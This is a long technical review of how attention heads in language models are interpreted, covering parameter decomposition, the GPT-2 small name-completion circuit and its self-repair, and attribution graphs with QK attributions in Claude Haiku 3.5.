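| L1H1 | More attention from a boundary token to itself |
| L1H2 | Mild, and only in the very recent past |
| L1H3 | Less clear; seems to favour a smaller set of boundary tokens at short range |
| L1H4 | Many tokens back |

The evidence here is weaker than for recent tokens. The researchers computed what the scores and attention patterns would look like if this pair were the only one, and compared them with the real patterns. They report no experiment that removes only this pair. They suppose the information helps the model close brackets and keep track of lists and quotations.

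One worked example supports this. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. When the researchers removed the output pieces of layer 1's attention that were active at "v", the probability fell to 0.015. Their adversarial search kept only one query piece at "v", q:316, and two key pieces at "<", k:329 and k:119. Both behaviours therefore seem to help carry the open bracket forward, although the ablation removed their combined output and did not test each one separately.

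Whether these are two behaviours is partly a matter of description. Because they share a query piece, one could say that L1H1 has a single preference based on distance, and that the preferred distance changes when the earlier token is a boundary. Naming them separately is probably more useful, because k:119 can be absent while k:329 is almost always present, but this choice affects any count of a layer's behaviours.

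The information the boundary behaviour moves is harder to summarise than the positions it attends to. At least 17 value pieces tend to be active along with k:119, and most of them have not been examined. Each of VPD's pieces, like each of Lorsa's units, writes along one direction, so a behaviour that moves many kinds of information still requires many pieces.

### One shared computation or several similar ones

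*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the spread of a piece's weights across heads is only weak evidence of shared computation, because pieces span all the heads of a layer by default. The ablation of q:316 is stronger evidence, since a piece may have some weight in a head without making any difference there.

VPD can also keep a behaviour to a few heads, as it does with the query piece q:308, which responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. This piece pairs with one key piece for "it" and another that responds most to "there", so the heads attend from the verb in "there is" or "it seems" back to the preceding word. Sometimes they attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Most of q:308's weight is in L1H3, some is in L1H5, and the other four heads have almost none, so the wider spread of q:316 is unlikely to be just a side effect of the method.

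This does not settle whether the heads share one computation or have each learned a similar one. q:316 could be split into six pieces that read from the same direction but each write to only one head. The pieces would sum to the original, so the model's behaviour would not change. But all six would be needed on nearly every token, so the penalty on importance would apply six times instead of once. Training therefore favours the single piece even if each head learned to attend to recent tokens independently.

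In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of its researchers conceded that VPD would have trouble telling a layer's circuits apart if there were many of them and all were in use at every position of every prompt. The two pieces behind recent-token attention are almost always in use, so they could be several circuits that VPD cannot separate.

To test whether a layer's heads divide the previous token's information or duplicate it, a researcher could remove q:316's block from one head at a time, then from several together, and measure the effect on predictions. If each head carries a different part, removing the block from different heads should harm different predictions. If the heads duplicate each other, there should be little harm until several have lost the block. Removing q:316 from all the heads at once can't distinguish these cases.

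### Whether this is attention superposition

Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition occurs in real language models, although they know of no confirmed example. Their article appeared in May 2026, a day before the web version of Goodfire's, so it is not a judgment on the published result. But three of Luger's co-authors had discussed the work with Goodfire's researchers, who thank them for technical input.

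The two groups mean different things by "superposition". Goodfire's researchers use it strictly, for a layer that has more behaviours than heads. They claim to have found distributed computations, but explicitly say that these need not involve superposition. Luger and colleagues use the term for any attentional feature spread across heads, but they ask for a stricter example, in which the behaviour is hard to interpret in any single head.

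| Standard | Recent-token attention in layer 1 |
|---|---|
| Several heads contribute to one behaviour | Met, if similar attention in several heads counts as one behaviour |
| The behaviour is hard to see in any one head | Not met, because L1H1 shows it plainly |
| The layer has more behaviours than the heads they share | Not shown |

Researchers would have labelled L1H1 a "previous-token head" without VPD, so the reasoning that ruled out the line-breaking heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 would exclude this case too. Luger and colleagues would also welcome an example of a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which looks interpretable when strongly active. The boundary behaviour is closer to this, since it appears at a different range in each head and no single head shows all of it. But a researcher looking at one head could still notice that it attends to punctuation.

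Counting behaviours does not yet show that Goodfire's own definition is met. Its researchers studied only three behaviours in layer 1, which has six heads. Many of the 720 products in each score contribute little, and some have overlapping roles, as the two key pieces paired with q:308 do, so the products can't be counted as 720 behaviours. Even a count well above six would not be enough, because a single head can do several jobs by itself. The researchers would also have to show that the jobs are spread over shared heads.

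The analysis of layer 1 provides part of the evidence needed to argue for superposition. L1H3 and L1H5 seem to take part in all three behaviours, while L1H1 takes part in two and L1H4 mainly in one. Because the groups of heads overlap, merging heads would not give one unit per behaviour. The two groups of researchers differ little on the facts. Goodfire has good evidence that heads in a layer share behaviours, but neither group has shown that a layer performs more behaviours than it has heads. The model is also tiny, so even a clear case in it would not show how common such sharing is in models like Claude Haiku 3.5.

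### Pieces that belong together across layers

All three attention behaviours come from studies of one layer at a time. The researchers say they have not examined how attention pieces in different layers might combine, for example into something like virtual attention heads. VPD allows units that span layers, because it can group rank-one pieces from any of the model's matrices into larger components. The grouping procedure searches for the shortest description of which pieces the model needs at each position, so it joins pieces that are usually needed together.

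One component found this way contains a piece of layer 1's value matrix and two pieces of layer 2's. The model needs all three mainly on opening angle brackets. The component spans layers in the sense that one label covers weights in both. But the doubt about the joint SAE for two layers applies here too, since both layers may just be reading the same bracket from the residual stream.

The grouping also misses links between token positions, because it compares pieces only at the same position. These links matter especially for attention, since a head's query and key usually come from different positions. The researchers give the example of an induction head, whose query and key pieces might never be active on the same token and so would not end up in one component.

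The bracket example contains such a link between layers. Layer 1 moves information about "<" forward to "v", which seems to help trigger a query for an opening bracket in layer 2. The key pieces that match this query are at "<". A component that included both ends of this link would have to track information across positions as well as layers.

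## Name completion in GPT-2 small, a task shared by heads in many layers

In GPT-2 small, heads in eleven of the twelve layers help complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with randomly chosen names. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of them. Their main measure, called the lead here, was the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, and it averaged 3.56. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the model also has to work out that a name should come next. The lead can miss this part of the task, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

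### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only a chosen target, such as the logits or the queries of certain later heads, and only through paths that did not pass through another head. If the lead fell, the head influenced that target directly. By making each head they found a new target, they identified 26 heads in seven classes.

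| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and send a similar signal |
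| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Fetch the signal and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Matter mostly once the name movers are gone |

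In "John went ... John gave", an induction head at the second "John" attends to "went" and would normally make "went" a more likely prediction. In this circuit, later heads instead use its output as a sign of where the first "John" was. The circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1, the other induction head in that layer. This fits the earlier finding that 5.1 needs two matching tokens in a row, because in these templates the two occurrences of the name follow different tokens.

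From the final "to", the S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". To find out what they carry from there, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the name, the position of its first occurrence, or both had changed. The resulting lead was roughly

lead ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name. The value of t is 1 if the heads signal the right name to avoid, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one of the two. So the heads mostly pass on a pointer, meaning "avoid the name at that place", and to a lesser extent the name itself. With both signals inverted, the lead was −3.16, and the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

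The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with ones that carried the wrong position lowered the lead at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name they had seen produced less than 8% of that effect.

The name movers then copy whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover's OV matrix, the name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

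None of these classes could complete the sentence alone. The name movers can copy a name, but they attended more to "John" when the researchers disrupted the signal from the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid but don't supply the other one. The duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second "John", so their results have no effect at "to" until a later head carries them there. The longest chain runs from a previous-token head to an induction head, then to an S-inhibition head and finally to a name mover.

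If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues admit that one could have guessed this result without studying any heads, but it supports the account.

### How much of the task the 26 heads explain

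When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the lead stayed within 0.46 of its original 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the fuzzier early-layer heads, did slightly better by this measure, coming within 0.1.

The smaller circuit's weakness appears only when researchers remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. Without its name movers, the 13-head circuit fails, but the full model can still do the task. The 26-head circuit passed this test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets one node at a time. For some of these sets, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The sets mixed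 heads from several classes, and nobody has explained why removing them does so much damage.

The circuit also leaves every MLP in place. Removing any one MLP except the first does little harm to performance, but removing all the later ones makes the task impossible. The 26 heads therefore account for how information about the names moves between positions, but not for everything the model computes to complete the task.

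### Removing the heads that copy the name

The three name movers have the largest positive direct effects on the lead. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed slightly became the main contributors, and the negative name movers suppressed the correct name less. One of them, head 10.7, began to promote it.

Such changes can hide a head's contribution, as a made-up example shows. Suppose head P copies the correct name and adds 3 to the lead. A later head B adds 2 minus half of what P adds, and a later head N subtracts 0.4 times what P adds.

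| Intervention | P | B | N | Lead | Fall in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 2.3 | |
| Remove P | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Remove B | 3 | 0 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Remove P and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Remove P, hold B and N at their usual outputs | 0 | 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.0 |

Removing P alone lowers the total by 0.3, a tenth of what P writes, which makes P look less important than B. The other 2.7 is offset because B adds 1.5 more and N no longer subtracts 1.2. The drops from removing P and B separately add up to 0.8, but removing both together lowers the total by 2.3.

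The 0.3 is P's total effect, which measures how much the model depends on P when later components can respond. The 3.0 is its direct effect, or how much of the lead P normally writes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that common tests of explanations assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. When this assumption fails, a head has no single importance score.

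In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in GPT-2 small. The lead on their prompts was 2.57, and removing the three name movers changed it by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The lead fell sharply when they removed the name movers but froze the heads their method had identified as backups at their normal outputs. This is good evidence that changes in those heads' outputs account for much of the repair.

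### Finding the backups

In the intact model, a backup head that writes nothing until another head fails looks the same as a head that has nothing to do with the task. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell the two apart. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed.

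This ranking put a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for chance. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. Adding the heads their method picked out to an incomplete circuit cut the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

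The 94% may overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by a related procedure. They removed the name movers, then took the heads outside the other classes whose direct effect was above a threshold. This measures how much a head contributes after the removal, not how much its contribution has grown. The outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7 must be the same as before, because these heads can't read the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, or of 10.0, which is in a later one. The two heads can still matter more once the name movers are gone, if their outputs then make more difference to the layers above, but "taking over" is a misleading description of what they do.

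The eight heads also handle names differently. Four behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the repeated name, and one attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. The label "backup name mover" therefore groups heads that matter after a particular ablation, and we can infer little from it about each head's role.

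### Whether anything switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair doesn't require any component to switch on. They changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from their normal values to their values on a sentence with the two names swapped, instead of deleting the heads. If a later head switches on when the name movers fail, its contribution should stay flat and then rise, but if it always responds in proportion, its contribution should follow a straight line, as B's does in the example above.

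Seven of the ten later heads tested responded linearly to the name movers' signal. All seven had negative slopes, so as that signal weakened, their support for the correct name grew or their opposition to it shrank. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, more than twice as large as the other nine heads' slopes combined. Much of the repair in this circuit may therefore be suppression that stops when there is less to suppress.

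Heads 10.1 and 10.6, both listed as backups, hardly responded. Head 11.10 was the only one with a clearly curved response, and the curve straightened when the researchers also controlled 10.7. Apparently 11.10 was responding to the name movers largely through 10.7, and the researchers would have missed this by studying either head alone.

The test covered only ten heads and one task. Ahmad and colleagues checked the lines against new steps, but only within the range they had already fitted, so another smooth curve might fit equally well. Still, a gradual response seems more plausible than a backup that acts only when a head fails, since ordinary text never removes a head and training would have had no occasion to prepare the model for it.

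Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes parts of a network, might have taught GPT-2 small to cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

One experiment removed whole attention layers, one at a time, while a 32-layer model completed 1,209 factual prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew in later layers, and by layer 23 they provided almost all of it. Researchers who look only for backup heads will therefore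 miss part of the repair, though the experiment doesn't show which heads were responsible because it removed entire layers.

Normalisation can also produce some repair, because removing a large vector from the residual stream can give everything else more weight. Ahmad and colleagues credit this explanation to Rushing and Nanda, who in 2024 also identified individual MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. In Ahmad and colleagues' tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

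*Every Ablation Is a Dose* and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) both report that copy suppression fades as its target disappears. For *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier information from Pythia-410M, one after another. As they did so, the backup heads' response grew and copy suppression fell almost to nothing. But when they cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads, the backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly. The backup heads must have been responding to something that other components passed on, so a diagram of direct connections would not have explained their response.

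### Separate contributions that add up

Several heads can also share a task without acting as backups for each other. Chughtai and colleagues found a pattern in factual recall that they call additive. A pattern counts as additive if several components independently raise the correct answer's score, they differ in which other answers they raise, and their effects on the correct answer add up, even if some of them raise another answer more.

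Their illustration is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to "true" for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For 6 the total is 0.5, for 4 and 9 it is −0.5, and for 5 it is −1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither part tests for divisibility by 6 on its own.

Removing either part makes the answer for 6 wrong, so single ablation shows that both matter, but it gives a poor idea of what they do. A researcher who tested only multiples of 6 might conclude that both parts test for 6. The remedy is to test each part on other inputs, such as 4 and 9, as Chughtai and colleagues did by tracking many wrong answers as well as the right one. They also swapped the outputs of the main relation heads between prompts about different subjects. On average this did not reduce performance, which supports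 their claim that these heads ignore the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues chose factual recall because they hoped to find attention superposition. They did not find it, but they suggest that it might explain the name-completion circuit. If so, the three name movers could be one behaviour spread over several heads, and the negative name movers could be part of the same unit rather than a strange "anti-circuit" that counteracts the others.

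These heads are the circuit's best candidate for a unit that spans layers, since they lie in layers 9, 10 and 11. The unit would have one short description, "copy the name, but not too confidently". It would also explain why the heads' separate effects predict their joint effect so poorly.

The evidence leans against the suggestion, though. Head 10.7 also suppresses copying on ordinary text, as in the "love and war" example, which has no names to move. The name movers can also be understood without it, because their OV circuits copy names whether or not a later head suppresses the copying. Two components can regulate each other and still be separate.

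### The same task in a single layer

The number of layers in GPT-2 small's circuit is weak evidence of how many the task needs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task. Each input is a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a final marker, after which the model has to output the other name. With six names there are only 60 possible sequences.

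A model with one layer and one head learned to choose between the two names but gave each a probability of about 50%. A second head in the same layer was enough for perfect accuracy. The first head attends about equally to the two opening names and promotes both. The second puts about half its attention on the repeated name, and its output lies closest to the correct name's direction minus the other's. In idealised form, the sum for Mary and John is

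(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 · Mary

No head has to pass another head information about which name to avoid. The real outputs are less clear-cut, because the second head also promotes both names to some extent.

The task is easier than GPT-2 small's because the repeated name always comes just before the marker, so a head can find it by position alone. In English sentences the name can be almost anywhere, and the model first has to detect that it is a repeat. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position information, accuracy fell to about 70%. GPT-2 small also has to predict other kinds of text with the same heads, and its circuit reuses general-purpose parts such as induction heads.

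Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. It performed about as well, but its second head depends on the first for its queries and values. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values cut accuracy by about 93%. The same small task can therefore be done by a sum within one layer or a composition across two, depending on the architecture, so finding a computation spread over many layers doesn't show that the task requires many layers.

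### Joint ablations and links between layers

Self-repair is a strong reason to ablate heads together, but a researcher can't try every combination, since the circuit's 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Removing whole classes of heads did not expose the circuit's worst gaps, and a greedy search found sets that nobody could interpret. A practical compromise is to remove one known group and measure how each other head's effect changes. This takes only two extra runs per candidate head, but the researcher has to choose the group first.

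Heads can also have a large joint effect without being a single unit. In the example, P and B have a joint effect nearly three times the sum of their separate effects, although each follows its own simple rule. The same result could come from two copies of one mechanism, two different mechanisms with the same output, or a head and its suppressor. To tell these apart, researchers need to hold some heads fixed while others change, and trace what each head passes to the next.

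The S-inhibition heads make sense only once we trace where their output goes. The output is a pointer that does not name the answer, and it enters the name movers' queries. Once that link is known, "fetch the position of the repeated name" adequately describes the S-inhibition heads on this task, and "copy the name you attend to" still describes the name movers. Merging the two groups into one unit across layers would be justified only if a joint description predicted something that the separate descriptions and the link do not, such as the damage from removing the sets of heads that the greedy search found.

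## Tracing attention from layer to layer with attribution graphs

Tracing how GPT-2 small completes names took a lot of manual patching, and the resulting circuit covers only one kind of sentence. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to trace a computation on almost any prompt, with learned features as the steps instead of heads. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude Haiku 3.5.

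The first attribution graphs showed what the MLPs do at each token but treated attention as fixed. They showed that information had moved from one token to another, but not which head moved it or why that head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues explained part of this later in 2025.

### Features that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts the outputs of all of them together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and can then contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If f^k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

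ŷ^l = Σ_{k ≤ l} f^k W_dec^{k→l}

Training penalises prediction error and feature activity. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

One feature can therefore represent information that several MLPs amplify in turn. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed them all into features in layer 1.

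Replacing every MLP with the CLT's predictions gives a "replacement model". The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the CLT's error at every layer and position, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. The resulting model's output matches the original's exactly, but only on that prompt, and the two models may still respond differently if someone changes a feature.

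### What one edge adds together

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs. Freezing attention makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear:

edge(s → t) = (activation of s) × (sum over all routes from s to t)

A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through the OV circuits of heads, but not through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold is applied. Since a short prompt can produce millions of edges, the researchers prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

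Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a feature that promotes that word's first letter in the right place. "National" hardly appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly because it changes where heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

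This omission is worse when the main question is where to attend. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attends to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Earlier work on induction heads had already explained this, so the researchers accept that one could see their graph as a step backwards.

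An edge also doesn't show which heads carried the information. Suppose a model has 12 heads per layer and two features are five attention layers apart. At each layer, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads, so there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible paths, even before counting the different tokens it could pass through. The edge gives only the sum of the contributions from these paths, and positive and negative contributions may cancel.

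### Dividing an edge among heads

Kamath and colleagues avoid long chains of heads by placing features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, so it can involve several heads in parallel but never in sequence.

To do this, they tried multi-token transcoders, SAEs on attention outputs, and SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. They chose the residual-stream SAEs because with the other two, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. The drawback is that this keeps the original MLPs, so effects through them are no longer linear, and an edge may describe the model only very close to the prompt.

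Suppose feature s is active at position j, and feature t is active at position i one layer later. The edge between them has a part that passes through the MLP, a part that stays in the stream and a part that passes through attention. The last of these is

Σ_h f_s f_t A^h_ij (d_s W_OV^h d_tᵀ)

where f_s and f_t are the features' activations and d_s and d_t their directions. Each term, called a head loading, gives one head's contribution to the edge. It is large when the head attends from i to j and its OV circuit turns s into something like t.

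The researchers then take the heads with the largest loadings and use the expansion from the first section to split each head's attention score for the same two positions into terms for pairs of features. They call these terms QK attributions. A reader can select an edge in the finished graph and see which heads carried it and which features made those heads attend there.

### How Haiku chooses option B

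One prompt asks what year the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The original graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and to the token "B" itself. It did not explain why Haiku used option B instead of A or C.

From earlier interventions, the researchers had guessed that the model works in four steps:

1. Attention copies the letter "B" to the token "1945".
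2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, a head's query matches that feature, so the head attends to "1945" and retrieves the letter.
4. With the letter now available, later heads attend to the "B" token itself.

Head loadings narrowed the search to a fairly small group of heads. Their QK attributions suggested that they favour correct answers on any prompt, because the constant part of the query interacts with the key-side features. They favour them more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. In simplified form,

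score(i, j) ≈ c_j (β + γ m_i)

where c_j is the strength of the "correct answer" feature at position j, m_i is the strength of the signal that a multiple-choice answer is due, and β and γ are fixed by the head's weights.

Suppose that β is 1, γ is 2, c is 1 at option B and 0 at the other two options, and the head divides its attention among these three options only. Without the multiple-choice signal, B scores 1 and gets e/(e + 2), or 58%, of the attention. With a signal of strength 1, B scores 3 and gets 91%. With these made-up numbers, the signal turns a weak general preference into a nearly definite choice.

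As described earlier, moving the "correct answer" feature from option B to a wrong option changed the model's answer. This is good evidence for the third step, but less direct evidence for the first and last steps, which concern how the letter reaches "1945" and what later heads do with it.

In the graph, the "correct answer" features seem to come from combining a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes hide the links between tokens at this point, so the researchers could not trace them further. They have explained how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it recognises the right year.

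The heads' labels apply only to this prompt. As described earlier, one head from this study also retrieves relevant content in text without multiple-choice questions.

### Steps that several heads share

For the Aunt Sally prompt, head loadings and QK attributions recover both steps of induction. One group of heads moves information about "Aunt" to "Sally", mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title preceding name" feature in the key. Another group then attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because it favours both names in general and names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead.

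They had to make this change in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it, much as in the self-repair experiments. They needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the others. Head loadings from an ordinary run can therefore show which heads carried the name, but not which heads would replace them.

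Even one head's attention can have more than one cause. When the name is "Mary Sue", the second "Mary" attends to "Sue" both because "Sue" follows an earlier "Mary" and because it is part of an aunt's name. The QK attributions contain strong terms for each of these matches but only weak terms for the mixed pairs:

| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
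| "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| Name of aunt or uncle | Weak | Strong |

A rank-one QK circuit could not do this. Its table would consist of products u_a v_b, so the product of the two strong entries would have to equal the product of the two weak ones. The interaction therefore needs at least two dimensions. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a "dramatic oversimplification", since several other pairs also contribute.

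Another group of heads helps Haiku complete *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

In the most revealing example, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow in one prompt and whether it is red in another. Features on "banana" feed into a "plausible properties" feature in the yellow prompt and a "discordant statements" feature in the red one. This is because the information travels through different heads in the two prompts, not because of differences between the "banana" features.

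"Concordance heads" attend more from the colour to "banana" when the two match, as with yellow, and "discordance heads" do so when they clash, as with red. On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one in the heads' queries. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

Scaling the output of one such head could reverse the answer, and scaling several strengthened the effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that each concordance head may check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clash is enough to reject it. If so, each concordance head does only part of the checking, but the experiments do not establish which part.

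The same heads also respond to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. The concordance heads attend more from "23" to the second number being added when it is 5, and the discordance heads do so when it is 6, which makes the sum wrong. The relevant query feature represents numbers separated by 5, so the model seems to check the relation without first computing the sum. A general description such as "attend when these things agree" covers both colours and sums. The weights give this description some support, because the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads.

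### Making attention outputs part of the graph

Before Kamath and colleagues' work, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs and combined them with CLTs, so that the graph showed the layer and position at which attention had moved information. They found that the added features helped moderately, but "not as much as we expected". The features often resembled those already in the CLT graph, or were ones a reader could have guessed.

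These features describe what information arrives at a token, but not why a head moved it there. They also aren't tied to particular heads, because the heads that contribute to a feature can vary between prompts. Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred multi-token transcoders, which show both where a feature's information comes from and where it goes. Attention-output SAEs are easier to train, though, because training can use one token position at a time.

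They also tried versions in which attention-output features could span layers. These cannot work exactly like CLT features, because the residual stream at one position does not contain everything attention will bring there from other positions. One design reduced error for a given L0 and simplified the graphs "somewhat" compared with ordinary attention-output SAEs. The researchers take this as some evidence for cross-layer representations in attention. This evidence has the same weakness as that from their two-layer value SAE, because a shared feature may only reflect information that persists or repeats.

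OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, has since replaced attention as well as the MLPs. According to its *Llamascopium* project page, the team introduced "complete replacement models" in February 2026. These combine transcoders with Lorsa, the attention replacement by He and colleagues. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention node lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, so readers can do the same kind of analysis as with QK attributions on a model with public weights.

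A Lorsa unit may attend for different reasons than the original heads. Each unit also belongs to a single layer, so the graphs trace links between layers without using attention features that span several layers.

### Replications and changes to the model

Other groups have independently reproduced the basic method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. According to a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, some features promoted larger numbers only when the starting year was close to a particular value, while others did so regardless of the year. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The resulting circuit looked somewhat different from one found earlier for the same behaviour,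 probably because transcoders favour narrow features.

The review reported no reproduction of the attention extension on open models. Some later studies still freeze attention, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to a model that processes images. Successfully replicating CLT graphs therefore does not mean replicating the explanations for attention.

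*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model so that there is less attention to explain. The graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" involved five heads in a retrained GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. The retrained model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attribution on an edge. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

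The smaller graph describes the retrained model, so the same five heads don't necessarily perform the task in the original. But the result suggests that a model can perform such a task with far fewer than the forty heads the original uses.

### What a graph can still miss

Softmax depends on the differences between attention scores, so the largest terms in a position's score may not explain why a head attends to it over other positions. In the multiple-choice prompt, suppose an "answer option" feature adds 5 to the score of each of the three options, while the "correct answer" feature adds 3 to B alone. The first would top the list of terms for B, but it would cancel out when comparing B with A and C. A better list for this purpose would show each term's contribution to B minus its average contribution to A and C.

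Another problem is that one concept may be spread across many features, which produces many small terms. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If the relevant match is divided among dozens of such features, each term may look unimportant even when the sum of the terms determines where the head attends. Grouping similar features by hand helps, but the result depends on who groups them.

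Reconstruction errors can stop a trace, because an error node feeds into later features but has no inputs of its own. One prompt disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the graph could not show how the model recognised the request.

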